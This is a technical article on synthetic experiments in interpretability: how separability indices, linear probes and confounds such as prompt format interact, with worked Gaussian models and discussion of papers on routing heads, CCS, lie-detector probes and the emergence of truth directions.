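| 0 | 0 | 14.3% |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.0017 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.0038 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.0067 | 90% |
| 6 | 0.0148 | 99% |

As with two classes, accuracy gets close to 100% while the index is still tiny. This curve depends heavily on the number of training examples. For Δ = 4, a readout built from the sample class means would reach about 58% accuracy with 50 examples per class and about 88% with 1,000. Without knowing the sample size, we can't tell whether an accuracy in the experiment reflects the separation of the classes or a lack of data.

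### Why the correlation follows from the design

Both columns of the table rise with Δ, so they must rise together. This also holds when the centres are not equally spaced. Increasing all the distances between them by a factor of *s* multiplies the between-class variance by *s*² and leaves the within-class variance unchanged, which always raises the index.

The best linear accuracy cannot fall either, if the noise is Gaussian and the readout may use constants. For a linear readout, doubling the distances is equivalent to halving the noise. Adding independent noise would then restore the original level, and each draw of it would only shift the readout's scores by constants. The accuracy at the original noise level is therefore an average over readouts with different constants at the lower level, and at least one of those readouts must do as well as the average.

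So a positive correlation was certain before the experiment began, unless training went badly wrong. The experiment can still show that the head can learn such classes in 1,024 dimensions, and how fast its accuracy rises. Because it varied only the distances, it doesn't test whether the index is a good predictor when tasks differ in other ways.

The index no longer tracks the best linear accuracy when the noise changes instead of Δ. With Δ held at 4, tripling the standard deviation in the 1,017 directions along which the class centres do not differ lowers the index from 0.0067 to 0.0007. The best linear accuracy stays at 90%, because a readout can give those directions no weight. In the original design, an index of 0.0007 would correspond to an accuracy of only about 40%.

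### "Independent of task-specific confounds"

Xu and colleagues conclude that greater separability within a task enables the head to perform better on it, "independent of task-specific confounds". This conclusion is fair for the generated data. Those points do not come from texts, so prompt format, question length and vocabulary cannot explain why the head became more accurate.

The claim lacks support for real tasks. The researchers left confounds out of the synthetic data, so it cannot show how much confounds contribute to the separability of real hidden states. For example, if programming questions about graphs use different words from those about strings, and GPT-5 is better at one kind, vocabulary could both produce the separation and help the head.

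One also cannot place the real tasks on the synthetic curve, because the synthetic experiment uses the separability index while the comparison of the four datasets uses SVM accuracy. The paper reports Fisher's ratios of about 2 to 3 for real data, but they come from linear discriminant analysis, so they are not comparable with an index based on the total variance.

More relevant evidence comes from *LLM Router* (2026), which predicts from one model's hidden states whether other models will answer correctly. It compared three geometric measures on real hidden states and found Fisher's separability the most useful for choosing layers. Like Xie and colleagues' classification results, this supports using a separability score to compare layers, but it does not show that the same score can rank tasks.

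### Choosing the "right" model is not the same as solving the task

The synthetic head is scored only on predicting the correct class, while the real system is rewarded whenever the final answer is right, and several models may be able to provide that answer. Suppose that all seven models can solve 80 of 100 questions, none can solve 10, and exactly one can solve each of the remaining 10. A head that picks the right model for those last 10 and a random model for the rest gets the maximum reward, 90%. If ties for the "best model" label are broken at random, the same head predicts the label only about 23% of the time.

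Xu and colleagues created such labels for a supervised version of the head, breaking ties at random. On RLPR, each model was labeled best on 9.8% to 17.3% of the 5,184 questions, close to the 14.3% expected from random labels. Many of these labels are probably weak evidence of which model suits a question. On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, GPT-5 was labeled best on 39.4% of questions.

Sakana AI, the company behind TRINITY, changed the training labels in its commercial successor, Sakana Fugu. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a head that still reads hidden states to choose a model but no longer assigns roles. The first training stage converts each model's average reward on a question into a target probability. Two models that do equally well get equal targets, so the head doesn't have to learn an arbitrary preference between them. A second stage uses sep-CMA-ES to train the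 head on the outcomes of whole tasks.

TRINITY's reward also depends on how the head is trained. When Xu and colleagues trained the coordinator with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, it chose among the models almost uniformly and scored 45.9% on MATH500. With sep-CMA-ES and a comparable budget, it scored 88.0%. Both runs used the same questions, candidate models and form of head, so a separability score calculated from Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states before training would have been the same for each.

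## What can synthetic experiments show about confounds in probing?

A synthetic experiment can measure the effect of a confound only if the researcher builds one into the data. For TRINITY, Xu and colleagues changed only the distances between class centres and did not add a confound. Research on probing uses three designs, which support different conclusions.

| Design | What the researcher controls | What it can show |
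|---|---|---|
| Generated vectors | The position of every point | How a readout or a separability score behaves for a given arrangement of points |
| Planted attribute | One property of the texts given to a real model | Whether a probing method picks up that property in real hidden states |
| Model trained on a known rule | The training data, and so the correct answer for every input | What kinds of hidden states training can produce |

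Experiments with generated vectors don't use a language model, so they can't show how common a confound is in real hidden states. Experiments that plant an attribute do test a real model, but only for that attribute. Models trained on a known rule are usually small, and their training data is much simpler than ordinary text.

### A model with a task and a format

Generated vectors can show how much accuracy a confound costs. The following model adds noise to the earlier example of a readout that relied on a confound it didn't need. A hidden state is:

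*h* = *a*·*T*·*u* + *b*·*S*·*v* + noise

*T* is the task label, for example +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. *S* is the format, +1 for commands and −1 for questions. The unit vectors *u* and *v* are perpendicular, and *a* and *b* set the strength of the task and the format. The noise has variance 1 in every direction. Both labels are equally common, and so are both formats.

If the format always matches the label in training, then *T* = *S*, and the class centres are at *au* + *bv* and −(*au* + *bv*). The best readout has weights proportional to *au* + *bv*. Its accuracy is:

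Φ( √(*a*² + *b*²) ) when *T* = *S*

Φ( (*a*² − *b*²) / √(*a*² + *b*²) ) when *T* = −*S*

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the readout scores 98.7% on data like its training data, but 9.0% when the format always disagrees with the label. If the label and format are independent, it scores the average of the two, 53.9%. A readout that used only *u* would score 84.1% in all three cases.

Separability can't reveal this problem. In every row of the next table, *a*² + *b*² = 5, so the distance between the class centres is the same.

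| *a* | *b* | Same kind of data | Label and format independent | Label and format always disagree | Readout using only *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 98.7% | 50.0% | 1.3% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 98.7% | 53.9% | 9.0% | 84.1% |
| 1.58 | 1.58 | 98.7% | 74.4% | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 98.7% | 94.9% | 91.0% | 97.7% |
| 2.24 | 0 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |

The training data in any two rows differ only by a rotation, which does not change the separability scores described earlier. The scores are therefore the same in the first row, where the hidden states contain no information about the task, and in the last row, where they contain no information about the format.

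Moving the class centres apart multiplies *a* and *b* by the same number. Doubling both, from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4, raises accuracy on data like the training data from 98.7% to almost 100%, but lowers it from 9.0% to 0.4% on data where label and format disagree. Halving the original values gives 86.8% and 25.1%. In this model, accuracy falls as separability rises when label and format disagree, and testing only on data like the training data would not reveal this.

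Changing *a* and *b* separately shows which of them a result depends on. Raising *a* from 1 to 3 while *b* stays at 2 adds just over one point to accuracy on the same kind of data, but raises accuracy on the reversed data from 9.0% to 91.7%. Raising *b* from 0 to 2 while *a* stays at 1 raises accuracy on the same kind of data from 84.1% to 98.7%, but lowers accuracy on the reversed data from 84.1% to 9.0%.

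The third factor is how often the format matches the label in training. If their correlation is *r*, some of the variation in format occurs within each class and acts as noise along *v*. With unlimited data, a least-squares readout then has weights of *a* on *u* and *rb*/(1 + *b*²(1 − *r*²)) on *v*. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, this gives:

| Format matches label in training | Weight on *v* (weight on *u* = 1) | Same kind of data | Independent | Always disagree |
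|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 98.7% | 53.9% | 9.0% |
| 95% | 1.02 | 94.6% | 60.8% | 23.2% |
| 80% | 0.34 | 87.9% | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Even a few exceptions help, since the weight on the format halves when they make up 5% of the examples. The reasoning benchmarks in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* correspond to the first row, because each reasoning type came from one dataset. Devbunova's training data with all four combinations of format and purpose are close to the last row.

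### When the task direction depends on the format

The model above assumes that the task shifts hidden states in the same direction whatever the format. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, drop this assumption. Their data have two properties, shape and colour. They compare the vector from circles to squares among red objects with the same vector among blue objects, and call the cosine of the angle between the two α. If a probe uses the red vector as its weights, its error on blue objects is approximately:

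Φ( −α‖*u*_blue‖ / (2σ_blue) )

Here ‖*u*_blue‖ is the distance between the two blue class centres, and σ_blue is the standard deviation of the blue objects' scores within a class. The formula assumes the probe's threshold lies halfway between the blue centres, so anyone applying a probe to a new format may first have to adjust its threshold.

Adding a third term *c*·*T*·*S*·*q* to the task-and-format model, with *q* perpendicular to *u* and *v*, makes the task direction depend on the format. Then α = (*a*² − *c*²)/(*a*² + *c*²). With *a* = 2 and *c* = 1, α is 0.6, and a probe trained only on commands scores 98.7% on commands and 91.0% on questions. With *a* = *c*, the probe does no better than guessing on questions. Training on a single format therefore removes the confound but doesn't guarantee that the probe will work in another format.

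### Planting an attribute in a real model's input

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) planted a meaningless attribute in prompts about film reviews by adding the word "Banana" to a random half of them and "Shed" to the rest. The researchers ran the prompts through the language model Chinchilla and applied methods that look for knowledge in hidden states without using labels. One of these, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

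With ordinary prompts, the methods identified the right answers well. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" to the prompts reduced their accuracy on the answers to 50%. PCA and k-means, a clustering method, instead separated prompts with "Banana" from those with "Shed". CCS did so perfectly in many runs but not in others, although the runs differed only in their random starting weights.

The task-and-format model explains why this can happen. If *T* and *S* are independent, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the variance is 5 along *v* and 2 along *u*. PCA therefore picks *v*, and a threshold on the projection onto *v* identifies the format 97.7% of the time and the task 50%. A probe trained on task labels would give *v* no weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence against trusting methods that don't use labels, but it doesn't show that a random extra word would mislead an ordinary probe.

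Results with planted attributes may also depend on the model and the wording. In another experiment from the 2023 paper, the prompt only implied the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS often found that opinion instead of the answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) could not replicate this with Mistral-7B. Most CCS probes on that model were accurate in every version of the prompt.

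Changing one property of a prompt can also change others. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes on true answers from a model with an ordinary system prompt and false answers from a model told to play an anti-factual character. The system prompt alone was enough to tell them apart. The paper therefore placed both kinds of answer after the anti-factual prompt, which removed this confound but left two others: the true answers now disobeyed the instructions and were less likely to come from the model.

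A probe whose training data included conflicts between truth and instructions had by far the best ranking score in this test, 0.976. It scored a perfect 1 on three further datasets designed to expose confounds. This comparison supports the researchers' view that some earlier probes partly detected compliance, and it matches the last table, where breaking the correlation in the training data reduces the weight on the confound.

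### Can a model encode a property it doesn't need?

The third design can test whether separability shows what a model uses, because the researcher decides what the task requires. In an early example, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe on a network trained on this set still identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

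Most of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

Ravichander and colleagues then used strings of letters to remove any influence of language. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. In smaller networks, the probes became less accurate while task accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that spare capacity affects how much irrelevant information a network encodes.

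The experiment shows that a probe can find a property the model doesn't need. It doesn't show that training causes networks to encode unneeded properties, because an untrained network might also carry information about the *c* from its input. The probes were nonlinear, so the results concern what a classifier can decode rather than linear separability in particular.

### Equally accurate, unequally separable

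In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output several independent features of the same input. An easy feature was the value of one element of the input, and a harder one was whether the sum of four other elements was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and the output for each was a linear readout of the last hidden layer.

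A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one around 5%. For a feature with two values, this share of the variance is the separability index. The network's own readouts were equally accurate for both features despite the tenfold difference in the index. A PCA plot of the layer showed two clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one.

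Some of this is unavoidable because the variances explained by independent features cannot add up to more than the total variance. If a hidden state encodes 100 independent features, their average index is at most 0.01, however easy they are to read.

The gap between the two features narrowed when the networks learned the hard feature first, so learning order explained part of it. Hard features can also be encoded in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which can spread their variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of examples explained less variance than features present in half of them, partly because a 10/90 split produces only 36% as much between-class variance as an even split when the distance between class centres is the same.

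The pattern has exceptions. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. In image networks without them, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for most of the variance. In ResNets, which have them, shape accounted for more, although it took longest to learn. Shape's larger share disappeared with images of three objects and two-way labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave the hard feature a slight advantage when the researchers combined it with the optimiser Adam and trained to convergence. A researcher who tested only one kind of network could easily have mistaken its bias for a general rule.

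Because the features were known, the experiments could also test which ones the networks used. Adding or subtracting the difference between a feature's class means changed the network's answer for that feature, but didn't affect its answer for the other feature unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, as one would expect if its classes are closer together.

### How can a truth direction form?

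Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, asked why language models separate true statements from false ones. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that recognises a false statement can better predict the text that follows.

The training sequences contain a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct in 99% of sequences and random in the rest. With many possible attributes, distinguishing the two kinds of sequence would reduce a model's loss on the second attribute by only about 0.08 bits per sequence. The reduction would be largest, at 1 bit, if half the sequences had correct attributes.

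A transformer with a single attention layer, trained on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, memorised the correct pairs within 1,000 batches. It then gave the memorised attribute a probability near 1, even after a false first statement. A linear probe could not separate true from false sequences until about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability after a false statement.

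The separation came from normalisation, which rescales each vector to a fixed length. In the trained model, the vectors for a subject and its correct attribute partly cancelled when the attention layer averaged them, so true statements produced shorter vectors. For example, if true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (1, 1) and (1, −1), no line separates the classes, because the true point is halfway between the false ones. Dividing each vector by its length leaves the true point at (1, 0) but moves the false ones to (0.71, ±0.71), so a threshold of 0.85 on the first coordinate separates them.

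Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases in small transformers of two to nine layers trained on English sentences about facts. The sentences again came in pairs that were either both true or both false. Each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiments don't test whether one truth direction would cover several types.

The evidence from pretrained models is mixed. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer to a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the mean hidden states of true and false statements at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable again. These results support the idea that the model uses context to predict how truthful the next statement will be.

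The researchers also examined training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. The probe's task was to tell whether the sentences before a statement were true or false.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe's ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, memorisation and separability rose together, without the long delay seen in the small model. The researchers suggest that this is because Pythia's training kept introducing new facts. The separation also grew gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalisation produced it. The small model therefore shows one way a truth direction can form, but probably not the way it forms in Pythia.

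The assumption about neighbouring statements also needs better evidence. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But in this kind of labelling, "false" means that the event did not happen. An accurate report that nobody died would count as false, so the figures don't show that false claims cluster together.

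### Which concepts become easy to read?

The truth study explains one concept. An earlier paper, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), proposes a more general explanation. In its simplified model of text, hidden concepts determine the next word, and the paper shows that next-token training and gradient descent together favour linear representations. It does not explain why some concepts are easier to read than others.

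*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (ICML 2026) proposes that when a model's hidden states have too few dimensions to keep everything, next-token training favours combinations of input features that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the combinations don't overlap, their priority depends on how common they are multiplied by how useful they are. A rare combination can therefore take priority over a more common one if it improves predictions enough. In the general case, the theory identifies a set of directions jointly, after allowing for correlations, and can't rank named concepts individually.

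The directions identified using the theory were the easiest to read linearly in generated data, trained transformers and pretrained language models. In the controlled experiments, steering along them was also the most effective and had the fewest side effects. Testing the same prediction in all three settings gives stronger evidence than testing it in generated data alone.

The theory concerns what a model keeps when space is short, so it is consistent with the results of Ravichander and colleagues. Their networks encoded the *c* in the strings even though it was useless for prediction, but the smaller networks encoded it less well. The truth study also fits the theory, because the truth direction took longer to form when false sequences were rarer and knowing about them helped prediction less.

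### When do synthetic results apply to real models?

Synthetic data is useful mainly because the researcher knows the ground truth and can change one factor at a time, which is rarely possible with real text. A single synthetic counterexample, however unrealistic, can also refute a general claim, but it can't show how often such cases occur in language models.

The main objection to synthetic experiments is that their results depend on the assumptions used to generate the data. Ravfogel and colleagues generated false statements by choosing attributes at random, whereas real falsehoods are usually plausible. When they trained the whole network on true sequences only, no truth direction appeared, although their simplified theory predicted one. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), theoretical work explains linear structure in the last layer, but experiments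 consistently find that it is stronger in the middle layers, for unknown reasons.

Matching the covariance of real hidden states would remove one of these assumptions. In the task-and-format model with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, suppose that the noise along *v* has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. The best readout then puts less weight on the format, so the confound lowers accuracy far less, even though the class centres haven't moved. Accuracy falls from 98.7% to 88.5% on the same kind of data, but rises from 9.0% to 67.8% when label and format always disagree. Adding *bSv* to stored hidden states would also keep the heavy tails of their real noise, though it would not show how the model encodes a format.

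Replication in pretrained models is a stronger test, but it has to test the mechanism as well as the outcome. Pythia-6.9B developed a linear truth direction, and if the researchers had checked only for that direction, normalisation would have seemed a good explanation for it.

Yang, Saxe and Latham proved that, in very wide two-layer networks, two common kinds of nonlinear function can only weaken the agreement between a concept's directions in different contexts. They therefore predicted that removing the nonlinear function from a transformer's feedforward block would make probes transfer better. Researchers had no other reason to expect this, so a successful test would give the theory more support. They tested the prediction in Gemma 4 E2B on 18 pairs of languages, with 80 word pairs each. Agreement improved for all 18, and the probes transferred at least as well as before for 17. In the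 image model DINOv3, agreement on shape improved or stayed the same at every layer.

The average gain in probe accuracy in Gemma was only about one percentage point, and removing the function alters the block's output in other ways. Comparing the removal with other changes of similar size to the same block would help show whether the predicted mechanism produced the gain.
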